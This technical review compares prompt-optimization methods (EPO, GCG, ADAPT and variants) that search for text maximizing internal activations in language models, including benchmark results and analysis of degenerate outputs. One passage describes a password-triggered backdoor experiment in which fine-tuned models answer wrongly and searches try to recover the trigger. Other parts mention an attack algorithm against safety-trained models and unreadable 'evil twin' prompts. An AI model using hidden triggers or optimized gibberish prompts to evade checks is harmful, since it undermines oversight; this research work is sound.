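With the limit, EPO and the scan gave broadly similar results, so EPO's advantage came from text that is very unlike the training data.

Thompson and colleagues applied the limit only to EPO's prompts, because the scanned text comes from the training data and is in that sense normal by definition. But if cross-entropy in the Pile is roughly normally distributed, about 2% of its 12-token slices have a cross-entropy above 6 nats. In a scan of 100 million tokens, that is a lot of text, and it includes the oddest passages in the corpus, such as broken code and lists of symbols. If the strongest examples often came from this text, applying the limit to both methods could have removed the scan's small lead.

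One EPO run processes less than 1% as many tokens as the scan, but a single scan covers every direction. If Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once per direction, the 350 runs processed about 320 million tokens and took around 19 hours of GPU time. EPO processes fewer tokens than the scan for up to about 108 directions. That threshold would be somewhat lower if the comparison included the gradient computations.

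They also measured how much the score drops when EPO's prompts are required to be fluent. For each direction, they found the most fluent prompt within a certain distance of the best score. At a distance of three standard deviations, the cross-entropies of these prompts were distributed much like those of the Pile. That is a considerable loss, because if scores were normally distributed, the baseline of taking the best of 1,024 random prompts would score only about 3.2 standard deviations above the average prompt.

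EPO's scores were substantially lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. The text may influence activations less in those layers. But the scores are measured in standard deviations of the activations on random prompts, so they would also be lower if those activations varied more in the middle layers.

A random direction is also an unusual target, because it probably isn't close to any one of the model's features. Ordinary text may contain many passages that activate a little of everything such a direction involves, which would favour a scan. A direction with a clear meaning could respond to only a few phrases, and a search that finds them could do much better than a scan that misses them. The result for the "example" neuron fits this idea, but the researchers also ran EPO 60 times on it.

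### Words made of two tokens

The case of "Italian" and "Spanish", where changing either token alone gives "Spanian" or "Italish", shows both why single-token swaps get stuck and how EPO can sometimes get past the problem. The activations and cross-entropies below are invented:

| Tokens | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ital + ian | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.60 | −2.0 |
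| Span + ian | 2.5 | 5.2 | 1.98 | −2.7 |
| Ital + ish | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.50 | −3.0 |
| Span + ish | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.60 | 1.0 |

A search with $\lambda = 1$ alone would not choose "Spanian" or "Italish", because both score worse than "Italian". At $\lambda = 0.1$, the small gain in activation outweighs the loss of fluency, so "Spanian" can fill that slot. One more swap gives "Spanish", which scores best at both weights. Selection with replacement lets it fill both slots, including the $\lambda = 1$ slot, which could not have reached "Spanish" by itself.

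In this example, "Spanian" scores better than "Italian" at any weight below 0.42, a range that includes three of the eight weights Thompson and colleagues used. The escape works only if "Spanian" activates the target more than "Italian" does. If the target responds only to the complete word, "Spanian" has no advantage at any weight.

Graham and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password. Each model's password was "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". They then used EPO and GCG to search for text that made the wrong answers more likely. EPO found the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, and neither found the longer ones. Graham and colleagues explain that a search that changes one token at a time gets no reward until the whole password is in place.

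That explanation is plausible, but the experiment, with about 50 prompts per method, is too small to confirm it. If a method had an independent 5% chance of finding each token of a two-token password, it would find both about once in 400 attempts, so the zeros would not be surprising even if half a password did give some reward. EPO's lead over GCG is also only one or two prompts.

The search can also get stuck when a phrase is in the wrong position. Suppose the target responds to "for example" at the end of the prompt, and the search has found a prompt ending in "for example the". Moving the phrase to the end by replacing tokens takes two changes, and after the first the prompt may end in "for example example" or "for for the". Deleting the last token would solve the problem in one step. Thompson and colleagues suggest adding insertions and deletions to future versions of EPO, and Cardoso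 and colleagues included both in the version they tested. That version still reached lower activations than separate GCG runs, but nobody has compared it with and without these operations.

Shabalin and colleagues let the search change several tokens at once. Each child gets one new token at a random position, and every other token has a 7.5% chance of changing. In one child in ten, the search also moves a token to another position. With 20-token prompts, about 1.3% of children change both tokens of a given two-token word, or one or two of each prompt's 128 children per round.

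Both replacements must also be the right ones. The search draws new tokens from the model's own predictions, with a random amount of noise added. If the search computes those predictions only once, from the old prompt, "Span" may be a likely choice for the first token, but the candidates for the second are still tokens the model predicts after "Ital", and "ish" is unlikely to be among them.

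## Letting language models propose the changes

Replacement tokens can also come from a language model's predictions. These tokens tend to fit the text so far, whereas those chosen using the gradient are expected to raise the score. Neither source has to be reliable, because the search runs the model under study on every candidate and keeps the best. The methods differ mainly in how much of the prompt a proposal changes and whether the proposing model gets any information about the target.

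### Building a prompt from left to right

Beam search starts with very short prompts and lengthens them. It keeps a fixed number of unfinished prompts, called the beam. At each step it extends every prompt in the beam with several likely next tokens, scores all the longer prompts, and keeps the best ones as the new beam.

Cardoso and colleagues tested the version used in BEAST, an algorithm for attacking safety-trained models. Their beam held 128 prompts, and each step scored 32 extensions of each one, for a total of 4,096. Producing ten-token prompts therefore takes ten steps and about 41,000 tests.

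The method is fast because it needs no gradients. One forward pass on a prompt gives both the target's activation, which the search uses as the score, and the next-token probabilities, which it uses to choose extensions. The text should also stay fairly fluent without a fluency term, since the search adds only tokens that are likely continuations.

However, beam search keeps a prompt only if the prompt scores well at every step. If the target responds only to "for example", a prompt that ends in "for" scores no better than any other, and the search may drop it before adding "example". Beam search also never revises earlier tokens, and when it scores only the last token, it tends to repeat whichever token activates the target.

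### Swaps, insertions and deletions

To swap a token in a finished prompt, the search picks a position and draws a replacement from the tokens the model predicts are likely there, given the preceding tokens. An insertion adds a token drawn in the same way, and a deletion removes one. The pass that scores the prompt already produces a prediction for every position, so the proposals need almost no extra compute.

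Two of EPO's creators introduced these operations in later work on attacks. Cardoso and colleagues included them in their version of EPO, where 50% of the changes were gradient-guided swaps, 20% were model-proposed swaps, 15% were insertions and 15% were deletions.

The predictions don't depend on the target, so many proposals are fluent but useless. The predictions also don't use any text to the right of the chosen position. In "She handed him the keys", the model proposes replacements for "handed" based only on "She". It may well suggest "was", which gives "She was him the keys". The search detects the problem only when it scores the new prompt, and only if the score includes fluency.

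In experiments with EPO on Gemma 1 2B, the search drew new tokens from the model's predictions, but usually only from those on the gradient's shortlist. For one child in five, it ignored the shortlist, which gave it access to the punctuation and formatting tokens that the gradient undervalues.

### Asking GPT-4o for new prompts

A larger model can rewrite a whole prompt at once. In EPO-Assist, Graham and colleagues pause EPO every 50 rounds, send GPT-4o its current prompts, ranked by activation, and ask for new texts of similar length that might activate the target. Some of these must be grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts, and at least one must stay close to the top prompt. The rest should be based on different guesses about what activates the target. EPO then continues from the new texts with its usual single-token swaps.

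A rewrite can replace "Italian" with "Spanish" in one step, a change that a search limited to single swaps may never make. GPT-4o receives no description of the latent and no dataset examples, so it has to infer the target's meaning from EPO's prompts. If those prompts are all variations on one sentence, they provide little evidence of that meaning.

One call to GPT-4o takes 6.8 seconds, while 50 rounds of EPO take about 52 seconds on the hardware Graham and colleagues used. Calling GPT-4o once every 50 rounds therefore adds about 13% to the running time, and a run of 150 rounds includes at most three calls.

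A more capable helper isn't always better. Graham and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the task of changing a story's next word:

| Helper model | Mean cross-entropy | Mean improvement in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.46 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.38 | 1.71 |

GPT-4o stayed closer to EPO's prompts, as the instructions asked, and kept more of their activation, while GPT-4o-mini mostly made them fluent. Yet when only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats counted, the version with GPT-4o-mini won 60% of the comparisons. This may be because the upper limit excluded more of the GPT-4o version's texts. If the cross-entropies are roughly normally distributed, the published spreads imply that about 40% of those texts exceed 9 nats, compared with almost none from the GPT-4o-mini version.

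### Refilling part of a prompt

EPO-Inpainting, the second extension by Graham and colleagues, uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. In training, LLaDA learns to restore masked tokens over several steps, using the text on both sides of each gap. It can therefore fill the gap in "She ___ him the keys" with a word that suits "him the keys" as well as "She".

Every 15 rounds, the search measures the target's activation at each token and freezes the 25% of tokens with the highest values. It also freezes each remaining token with 25% probability, to preserve some of the sentence's structure, and LLaDA refills the rest. In a 36-token prompt, the search freezes 9 tokens for their activation and about 7 at random, and LLaDA replaces about 20. Each call to LLaDA takes roughly half a second, which adds 3 or 4% to the running time.

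This procedure assumes that tokens with high activations are worth keeping, but a token's activation can depend on earlier tokens that have none. Suppose a latent is active on "bank" only if "river" came earlier. The search will freeze "bank", but "river" may have an activation of zero, so LLaDA has up to a 75% chance of replacing it. The latent then turns off unless the replacement also suggests a river. Graham and colleagues don't specify whether the old prompt stays in the population as a fallback.

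### ADAPT's two stages

ADAPT uses beam search to find a good starting point and then improves it with both kinds of swap. Cardoso and colleagues designed it after noticing that GCG's results depended heavily on its starting prompts.

The first stage runs three beam searches, starting from 5,000 single-token prompts. Each search lengthens its prompts by inserting tokens in the middle as well as appending them at the end, so it can add context before a word that already activates the latent.

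Starting with so many tokens helps because most latents are inactive on most text. The 5,000 starting tokens are about 2% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000. If the search draws them uniformly at random and 100 different tokens each activate the latent on their own, there is an 86% chance that the starting set includes at least one of them. If only one token activates the latent, the chance is only 2%, so the search usually has to find that token later through an extension or a swap.

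The second stage lasts 25 rounds. Each round uses either gradient-guided or model-proposed swaps, chosen by a coin flip, and generates 32 candidates per prompt. ADAPT keeps 20 prompts in model-proposed rounds and 10 in gradient-guided rounds, because model-proposed swaps don't need a backward pass. The first stage can return prompts shorter than the intended ten tokens, and ADAPT lengthens them by inserting tokens during the model-proposed rounds.

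The three groups stay separate unless the user merges them late in the run. Keeping them separate maintains variety in the population and can give a researcher several independent examples for the same latent.

### How much the EPO extensions help

Graham and colleagues collected 205 SAE latents for their benchmark, from the middle and late layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They sorted the latents by three properties:

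| Property | What it measures | Example at the low end | Example at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | The share of tokens that activate the latent | Semicolons | The word "I" |
| Vocabulary diversity | The range of tokens or concepts that activate it | The word "off" | German text |
| Spread | Whether it responds to single tokens or whole passages | Question marks | Capitalised text |

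With three levels for each property, there are 27 combinations, and the benchmark has at least two latents for each. (Graham and colleagues call the third property locality and label its levels local, regional and global.)

The published results for these latents cover only half the set. The appendix restricts its SAE results to 102 Gemma latents, and the win rates in the main text are the same ones, apart from a difference of less than a point in one entry. There are no separate results for Llama. The following comparisons use the highest activation in each prompt and count only texts between 3 and 9 nats:

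| Comparison | Wins | Losses | 95% interval for wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO against GCG | 92.4% | 6.3% | 86.2–97.5% |
| EPO-Inpainting against EPO | 60.0% | 37.0% | 50.5–69.6% |
| EPO-Assist against EPO | 57.0% | 38.0% | 47.4–66.3% |
| EPO-Inpainting against EPO-Assist | 56.0% | 42.0% | 46.0–65.7% |

The result for GCG is based on fewer latents than the others because GCG produced a text within the range for only 80 of the 102. The percentages match 73 wins and 5 losses for EPO on the 79 latents where both methods produced one. If a missing text counted as a loss, EPO would lead by 95 latents to 6.

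EPO-Inpainting has a modest lead over plain EPO. Excluding ties, it won on 60 latents and lost on 37, and a fair coin would give a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. The same figure is about 6% for EPO-Assist against plain EPO, and about 19% for the two extensions against each other. This is some reason to prefer either extension to plain EPO, but little reason to prefer one extension to the other.

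Both extensions helped most on latents with a diverse vocabulary. That makes sense for EPO-Assist, because GPT-4o can recognise a common theme in several prompts and suggest other words that fit it. A language model can contribute less when a latent responds to one word.

The proposals may not have to be fluent. Any large change every 15 or 50 rounds might help a search that has got stuck. The extensions also produced more texts (948 for EPO-Assist and 968 for EPO-Inpainting, compared with 838 for EPO), which suggests that they kept the population more varied. Refilling the gaps with random tokens would show how much LLaDA's fluency contributes, but Graham and colleagues didn't test this.

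GPT-4o did poorly without a search. Graham and colleagues gave it each latent's description and top dataset examples and asked it to write texts that would activate the latent more. Within the fluency range, the texts averaged 0.45 times the top dataset activation, compared with 3.11 for EPO, 3.56 for EPO-Assist and 3.79 for EPO-Inpainting. But GPT-4o wrote only about six texts per latent and was never given their activations, so the experiment didn't test how well it would do with repeated feedback.

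In the story task, EPO-Assist's advantage was mainly fluency. About 76% of its texts fell within the range, compared with 40% of EPO's, partly because EPO often found awkward shortcuts such as inserting the target word. When only texts within the range counted, EPO-Assist beat EPO on 68.8% of stories. Across all texts, EPO improved the logit difference more on average, by 2.40 compared with 1.74. GPT-4o did better than both, but it was given the target word, and EPO-Assist's helper was not.

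### ADAPT against the older methods

Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, spread from layer 3 to layer 25. They sorted latents by the same three properties, using automatic measures. Density came directly from Neuronpedia, as the share of tokens that activate the latent, and they calculated the other two from the latent's top dataset examples. For $N$ examples, locality is

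$$\text{locality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\max_i a_i^{(j)}}{\sum_i a_i^{(j)}}$$

where $a_i^{(j)}$ is the activation at token $i$ of example $j$. A latent that is active on one token per example scores 1, and one that is equally active on ten tokens scores 0.1. Diversity is the number of different tokens with the highest activation, divided by $N$. If the same word has the highest activation in all of 20 examples, the diversity is 0.05.

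They sampled 81 latents per layer from the 27 combinations. (The paper gives four latents per combination, but that would make 108, so the number was probably three.) The score was the activation at the last token, with no limit on cross-entropy. Each cell below gives the share of latents on which the method in the row reached the higher activation:

| Method | Against GCG | Against BEAST | Against EPO |
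|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |

The results by layer support combining the older methods. GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers, BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones, and they often succeeded on different latents. ADAPT's average was the highest or close to the highest in every layer.

This benchmark slightly disadvantages ADAPT, because its fluency penalty somewhat reduces the activation it reaches, and GCG has no such penalty. But ADAPT also tests more prompts. With six prompts, 32 candidates for each and 50 rounds, GCG tests about 9,600. ADAPT's second stage tests about 12,000 on average, and its beam searches add at least 13,000, though many of those are shorter. The extra tests can't fully explain ADAPT's better results, since BEAST tests about 41,000 prompts and still does worse than GCG.

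The benchmark doesn't show which part of ADAPT is responsible for its lead. Cardoso and colleagues ran experiments on GCG's weaknesses that support the design, but they didn't test ADAPT without the beam search, the model-proposed swaps or the separate groups. The beam search might therefore account for most of the gain or only a little of it.

Cardoso and colleagues also did not compare against EPO-Assist or EPO-Inpainting. They excluded methods that call a large language model through an API, arguing that feature visualization needs a quick run for every latent. But EPO-Assist looks more practical than this implies, since three calls take about 20 seconds according to Graham and colleagues, and an ADAPT run takes about 80.

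### Why GCG and EPO change places

EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents in one benchmark and lost to it on 63.2% in the other. Both used SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, but the conditions differed in almost every other respect:

| Condition | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents compared | 79, middle and late layers | 486, early to late layers |
| Fluency limit | 3–9 nats | None |
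| Activation scored | Highest in the prompt | Last token |
| GCG prompts per latent | One in each of three runs | Six, optimized separately |
| EPO population | Eight in each of three runs | Six in one run |
| Tokens per prompt | 36 | 10 for GCG, 8–15 for EPO |
| Rounds | 150 | 50 |

The fluency limit increases EPO's lead over GCG, because it removes most of GCG's output and leaves most of EPO's. But EPO's average activation was also well above GCG's before Graham and colleagues applied the limit, which suggests that EPO would have led without it, though probably by less. This evidence is imperfect because it averages over texts, while the win rate compares the best text for each latent.

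The number of attempts is at least as important. In one benchmark, GCG had three prompts per latent, against 24 across EPO's populations. In the other, GCG and EPO had six each, and GCG's six were independent. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same prompt, the median gap between the best and worst runs was 20% of the top dataset activation. If the results of such runs are roughly normally distributed, the best of six independent runs will exceed the average run by about 15% of that activation. This could easily change which method wins on latents where the two are close.

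A second experiment by Graham and colleagues suggests the same thing. When the search maximized the mean activation across tokens, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even though the fluency limit of 3 to 9 nats still applied. GCG had 2,391 texts this time, about 23 per latent, compared with 306, about three per latent, in the experiment on the highest activation. It therefore probably had many more attempts. The target also changed, and scores based on the mean were erratic, so this is only weak evidence. The result does show that EPO doesn't always win under the fluency limit.

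De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran a third comparison, in which the methods differed less. They took 64 activation vectors that Qwen3.6-27B had produced while reading real text and searched for prompts whose activations pointed in the same direction. Both methods used 32-token prompts. GCG improved one prompt, testing 512 candidates per round for 150 rounds, for a total of 76,800 tests. EPO improved three prompts, testing 85 candidates for each per round for 300 rounds, for a total of 76,500 tests.

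With nearly equal numbers of tests and no fluency limit, GCG and EPO performed similarly. GCG's cosine similarity was higher by 0.034 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.067). This lead disappeared when the researchers subtracted the model's average activation before calculating the similarity, but neither search had optimized that version of the score. EPO's prompts averaged 4.91 nats, while GCG's averaged 13.22, about the same as random tokens. A limit of 9 nats would have excluded most of GCG's prompts and given EPO a clear win.

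The effects of the fluency limit and the number of attempts are therefore each large enough to change the result, but the published data don't show how much of the reversal is due to each. The effects of prompt length and number of rounds are even harder to separate, because they changed together. GCG had about four rounds per token in one benchmark ($150/36$) and five in the other ($50/10$), so the shorter runs weren't necessarily less thorough. The shorter runs may still have hurt EPO, which also has to improve fluency and normally runs for longer.

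Cardoso and colleagues could measure the effect of the limit without new searches by calculating the cross-entropy of their finished prompts and comparing only those between 3 and 9 nats. Measuring the effect of independent attempts would take new runs, with the same number of tests for each method.

### Training a model to write the prompts

In all these methods, the language model that proposes changes has had no training for the task. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained one for it, using a copy of Qwen3.6-27B that takes a direction as input and writes text that activates it. The copy first learned from 8 million pairs of directions and matching texts. It then practised by reinforcement learning, which means that it wrote several texts for each direction and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score was

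$$s(v, x) = \max_{t} \cos\!\big(v, h_t(x)\big)$$

where $v$ is the direction and $h_t(x)$ is the original model's residual stream at token $t$ of the text $x$. During reinforcement learning, the maximum covered only the last 16 tokens, and longer texts lost a small amount.

The score has no fluency term, but the texts are still readable, presumably because the copy started as an ordinary language model and still writes like one. A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, assigned them a slightly higher probability than the real passages that had produced the target activations. Choosing the best of 64 texts instead of taking one at random raised the average similarity from 0.80 to 0.87 without making the text less fluent. A search that changes individual tokens usually loses fluency when it makes a gain like that. De Schamphelaere and colleagues warn that more training against the same score could still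 lead to degenerate text, though they didn't test this.

On the 64 activation vectors from the comparison of GCG and EPO, a single text from the trained model for each vector had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.39 for GCG and 0.40 for EPO. These similarities were computed after subtracting the average activation, so they don't measure exactly what GCG and EPO were maximizing. The targets also suit a model trained on text, because each came from a real passage. A scan of 10 million tokens did better than GCG on 80% of the targets and better than EPO on 88%.

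SAE latents were harder for the trained model. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested 512 latents that it hadn't seen in training and took the best of eight texts for each:

| Result | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| The latent was active | 89% |
| The activation reached half of the highest in the corpus | 78% |
| The activation exceeded the highest in the corpus | 31% |

In the benchmark by Graham and colleagues, EPO beat the top dataset example on about 95% of latents, but the two results aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and SAEs, and the benchmark's latents were chosen by hand. Neither EPO nor ADAPT has results on these 512 latents, so we don't know whether a slower search would reach higher activations. *SAEExplainer* (2026) also uses activations to train a language model, but it trains the model to explain latents rather than to write prompts.

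For 6.5% of the latents, none of the trained model's 64 texts activated the latent. Failures were more common for rare latents and for those that depend on a token's place in a structure. The failure rate was 29% for latents related to lists and tables but 0.1% for those related to topics. Text that activates the latents does exist, because another language model could write it after reading passages from the corpus that activated the latent. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone doesn't always contain enough information about the context in which the latent is active. A search that tests its candidates can get information about that context from their scores, whereas the trained model writes all 64 texts without receiving any scores.

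## How and why the search produces degenerate text

The search maximizes the score the researcher specifies, and some high-scoring text reveals little about the target. If the score ignores fluency, the search usually produces gibberish. Rewarding fluency removes much of the gibberish but creates new problems, because clearly unnatural text can have low cross-entropy.

### Gibberish

Thompson and colleagues list eight prompts from an EPO run on a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B. These four show how the text breaks down as the activation rises:

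| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap` | 2.59 | 82 | 4.40 |
| `HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In` | 4.71 | 549 | 6.31 |
| `Record Company) and other discoursing folkspackage.[^` | 5.89 | 2,057 | 7.63 |
| `OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent` | 6.71 | 156,520 | 11.96 |

The highest activation in the list with a perplexity below 100 is 2.59, which is 39% of the list's maximum.

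One cause is that fluent text is extremely rare among possible prompts. A 12-token prompt with a cross-entropy of at most 6 nats has a total surprise of at most 72 nats, so the model gives it a probability of at least $e^{-72}$. The probabilities of all 12-token prompts add up to 1, so at most $e^{72}$ of them can be this fluent. As a share of all possible prompts, that is at most

$$\frac{e^{72}}{50{,}000^{12}} \approx \frac{1.9 \times 10^{31}}{2.4 \times 10^{56}} \approx 8 \times 10^{-26}$$

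A search that starts from random tokens almost certainly starts outside this tiny region, and nothing in a pure activation score moves it inside.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the search could still end in fluent text if fluent text activated the target most. Gibberish often activates it more, because a sentence needs many of its tokens for grammar, while gibberish can use every position to raise the activation a little. GCG will accept a swap that adds 0.01 to the activation even if it ruins the sentence. At positions that don't affect the target, all tokens score equally well, and very few of the 50,000 would fit the surrounding text.

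### Unreadable prompts that work

Gibberish can be a very good solution to the problem that the search was set. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable prompts that have the same effect as readable ones. They took a readable prompt $p^*$, sampled 100 answers to it from the open chat model Vicuna-7B, and used GCG to find the prompt $p$ that makes those answers $d_1, \dots, d_{100}$ most probable:

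$$p = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{100} \log P(d_i \mid p)$$

This is equivalent to minimizing an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

which is zero when both prompts lead to the same distribution of answers. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, so the search can ignore it. For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 the same answers and asked it to guess the prompt.

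| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | KL | Result of the search | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | `Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect` | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | `Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno` | 3.7 |

A divergence of 4.4 means that a typical answer is about 80 times less probable after the gibberish than after the original prompt. For GPT-4's question about stars, the factor is about 12 million, even though the question means nearly the same as the original. The measure must therefore depend heavily on the exact wording of the answers, not only their subject.

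Across 100 prompts, GCG came closer to the original than GPT-4 did on 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens, and on 92% when it started from one of GPT-4's guesses. It didn't always find a close match. For the prompt "I started eating healthier", the best result from any version of the search had a divergence of 17.7.

Melamed and colleagues then added a fluency penalty. (The printed formula has the wrong sign and would reward improbable prompts, but the paper describes a larger penalty as giving more natural ones.) The version without the penalty came closer to the original on 70% of the prompts. The penalized prompts contained fewer strange tokens but were often still unreadable. One result for "When were atomic weapons first used?" was `createdhöokercussionгда when atomic weapons född used`.

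That prompt had a divergence of 0.7, while its counterpart without the penalty had 4.4. However, the two searches started from different guesses by GPT-4, with divergences of 6.3 and 28.3, so the difference between two individual prompts can reflect their starting points more than the penalty. The 70% figure is better evidence that making prompts more fluent worsened the results, because it averages over 100 pairs.

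They also tried keeping only the tokens that occurred in an English corpus, which removed about 15,000 of the model's 32,000 tokens. This got rid of the foreign scripts and special characters without significantly changing the divergence. The result still wasn't English, because a random sequence of English word pieces is unlikely to be grammatical. For an SAE latent that responds to code or Russian, this restriction could also remove the tokens that activate it.

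The target in these experiments was the model's output rather than an internal activation, but they suggest that a longer or better search won't necessarily produce sentences instead of gibberish, because the gibberish may score higher than any sentence.

### Whether such text carries meaning

The prompts from Vicuna-7B also worked on other models. GPT-4 judged whether each answer responded to the original prompt, and gave the top mark to 71 of 100 answers from Vicuna-7B itself, 75 from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. This is partly because a prompt that contains "aerate soil" will probably lead any capable model to write about aerating soil.

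Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues examined what the individual tokens do in *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024). They took passages from Wikipedia, let Pythia-6.9B continue them, and used a variant of GCG to find ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. They found 208 such prompts and deleted tokens from each, one at a time, for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts and removed about 20% of all tokens. Digits, punctuation, code and odd characters made up 47% of the deleted tokens but 24% of those that remained. The search had to fill ten positions, so some tokens probably only made up the length.

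The same deletion test would clean up the output of an activation search with little compute, by removing any token whose deletion barely lowers the activation. The result still won't be a sentence, because most of the strange text remains.

Next, Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position. Half the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that preserved the continuation, often close in meaning to the original, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Other tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes. Almost nothing could replace the last token, which usually led naturally into the continuation. In one unreadable prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada".

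Melamed and colleagues had found fewer idle tokens. Replacing a single token with a placeholder for unknown text generally changed the model's output, measured by KL divergence, more for their optimized prompts than for natural ones. The two results are compatible, because a placeholder may disturb the model more than a deletion or a common word would, and KL divergence is sensitive to small changes in probability that leave the continuation the same. Natural text also contains idle tokens. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation.

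Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can answer questions from unreadable text. They searched for strings from which two models could reconstruct a given passage, then gave those strings to other models along with ordinary questions. Some passages described invented entities, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Others came from simple maths problems. These are the average accuracies of five models that the search had not used:

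| Version of the passage | Invented entities | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Optimized gibberish | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with extra characters | 54% | 27% |

The shuffled version contains all the original words, so keywords alone can't explain why the gibberish did better. But the search selected these strings because models could recover the passage from them. A search for high activation doesn't select for this, so although the experiment shows that gibberish can carry meaning, it doesn't show that a neuron's highest-scoring gibberish does.

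Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions rewritten as gibberish, and the models answered about as well as they did after training on readable instructions. This is weaker evidence that the gibberish carries meaning, because on two question-answering tests Llama-3-8B did about as well after training with blank instructions as with gibberish ones.

Prompts that produce the same output can also produce different activations inside the model. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* reports that most tokens in optimized prompts are rarer in the training data than those in their natural counterparts. *Intriguing properties of language models*, a George Washington University summary of the same research, reports that the two kinds of prompt look similar in the early layers of chat models, diverge in the middle layers and become similar again near the output. A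 latent in a middle layer could therefore respond quite differently to two prompts that lead to the same answer.

### Repetition

A fluency reward that penalizes gibberish may still allow repetition. In the experiments with EPO on Gemma 1 2B, one SAE latent responded to the word "quite". Some of the prompts that activated it most were hard to read and repeated "quite" many times. Attention may have carried information from the earlier copies to the later ones and raised the activation there.

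Repetition can also lower cross-entropy, because language models expect repeated text to continue. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) describes this as self-reinforcement. If the context already contains $N$ copies of a sentence with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_L$, the average probability of the tokens in the next copy is

$$\text{TP}_N = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} P(w_i \mid N \text{ copies},\, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

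This average rises almost steadily with $N$. Ten repetitions raised it substantially in every model tested, including models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and a single repeated token was enough to start the effect. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) later found the same pattern in speech models, using a word that hadn't come up before. The more often the researchers inserted "purple" into a conversation, the more often the model repeated it in the next 20 seconds.

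Suppose a prompt is the word "quite" written 12 times. The first "quite" might have a surprise of 9 nats, the second 4, the third 1.5 and the remaining nine 0.2 each. The average is 1.36 nats, far below the 3.7 nats that ordinary text from the Pile averages. At a fluency weight of 1, the repetition would score 2.3 points better than an ordinary sentence with the same activation.

*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that repeated sentences reinforce themselves more strongly when their initial probability is higher, and that the effect is smaller for random tokens. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found that reinforcement was less frequent for longer sequences of tokens. A fluency reward should therefore be most vulnerable to repeated short, common words and phrases.

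In the "quite" example, a stronger fluency reward helped. The researchers instead showed prompts with lower activation and lower perplexity, which were easier to read. A stronger reward won't help when the repetition itself has the lowest cross-entropy. Graham and colleagues' lower limit of 3 nats can catch such text, but it can also catch some ordinary prose. ADAPT's threshold only removes the incentive to repeat.

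A more direct remedy is to penalize repeated tokens, but this would fail for latents that really do respond to repetition. The same SAE had one that was active when a token occurred several times in a row. One way to tell the two cases apart is to compare the activation on a single "quite" in an ordinary sentence with the activation on a run of them. If the two activations are nearly equal, the latent is probably responding to the word rather than to its repetition.

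### What the average hides

Cross-entropy is an average over the prompt's tokens, so one strange token affects it less in a longer prompt. If one token becomes 12 nats more surprising and the others stay the same, cross-entropy rises by 1 nat in a 12-token prompt and by a third of a nat in a 36-token prompt. At a fluency weight of 1, the search would accept that token if it raised the activation by more than 1 in the shorter prompt, or by more than a third in the longer one.

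Very different prompts can therefore have the same cross-entropy, as these invented examples show:

| Surprise of the 12 tokens | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 at 4 nats | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Eleven at 3 nats, one at 15 | 4.0 | 15.0 |
| Six at 0.2 nats, six at 7.8 | 4.0 | 7.8 |

All three are close to the average for the Pile. The second contains a token that the model gave a probability of about one in three million. The third could be half repetition and half jumble, and a cross-entropy band of 3 to 9 nats would accept it.

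The same thing happens in published prompts. For a neuron in layer 27, Thompson and colleagues list "wont get it. I think Jace is the best m" and a version with "surprise" instead of "best". The swap raises the activation from 2.27 to 3.02 and the cross-entropy from 3.37 to 4.13 nats per token. Over 12 tokens, that increase of 0.76 nats adds up to 9.1, so the second prompt is about 9,000 times less probable than the first. It still falls well within the range that the researchers treat as normal.

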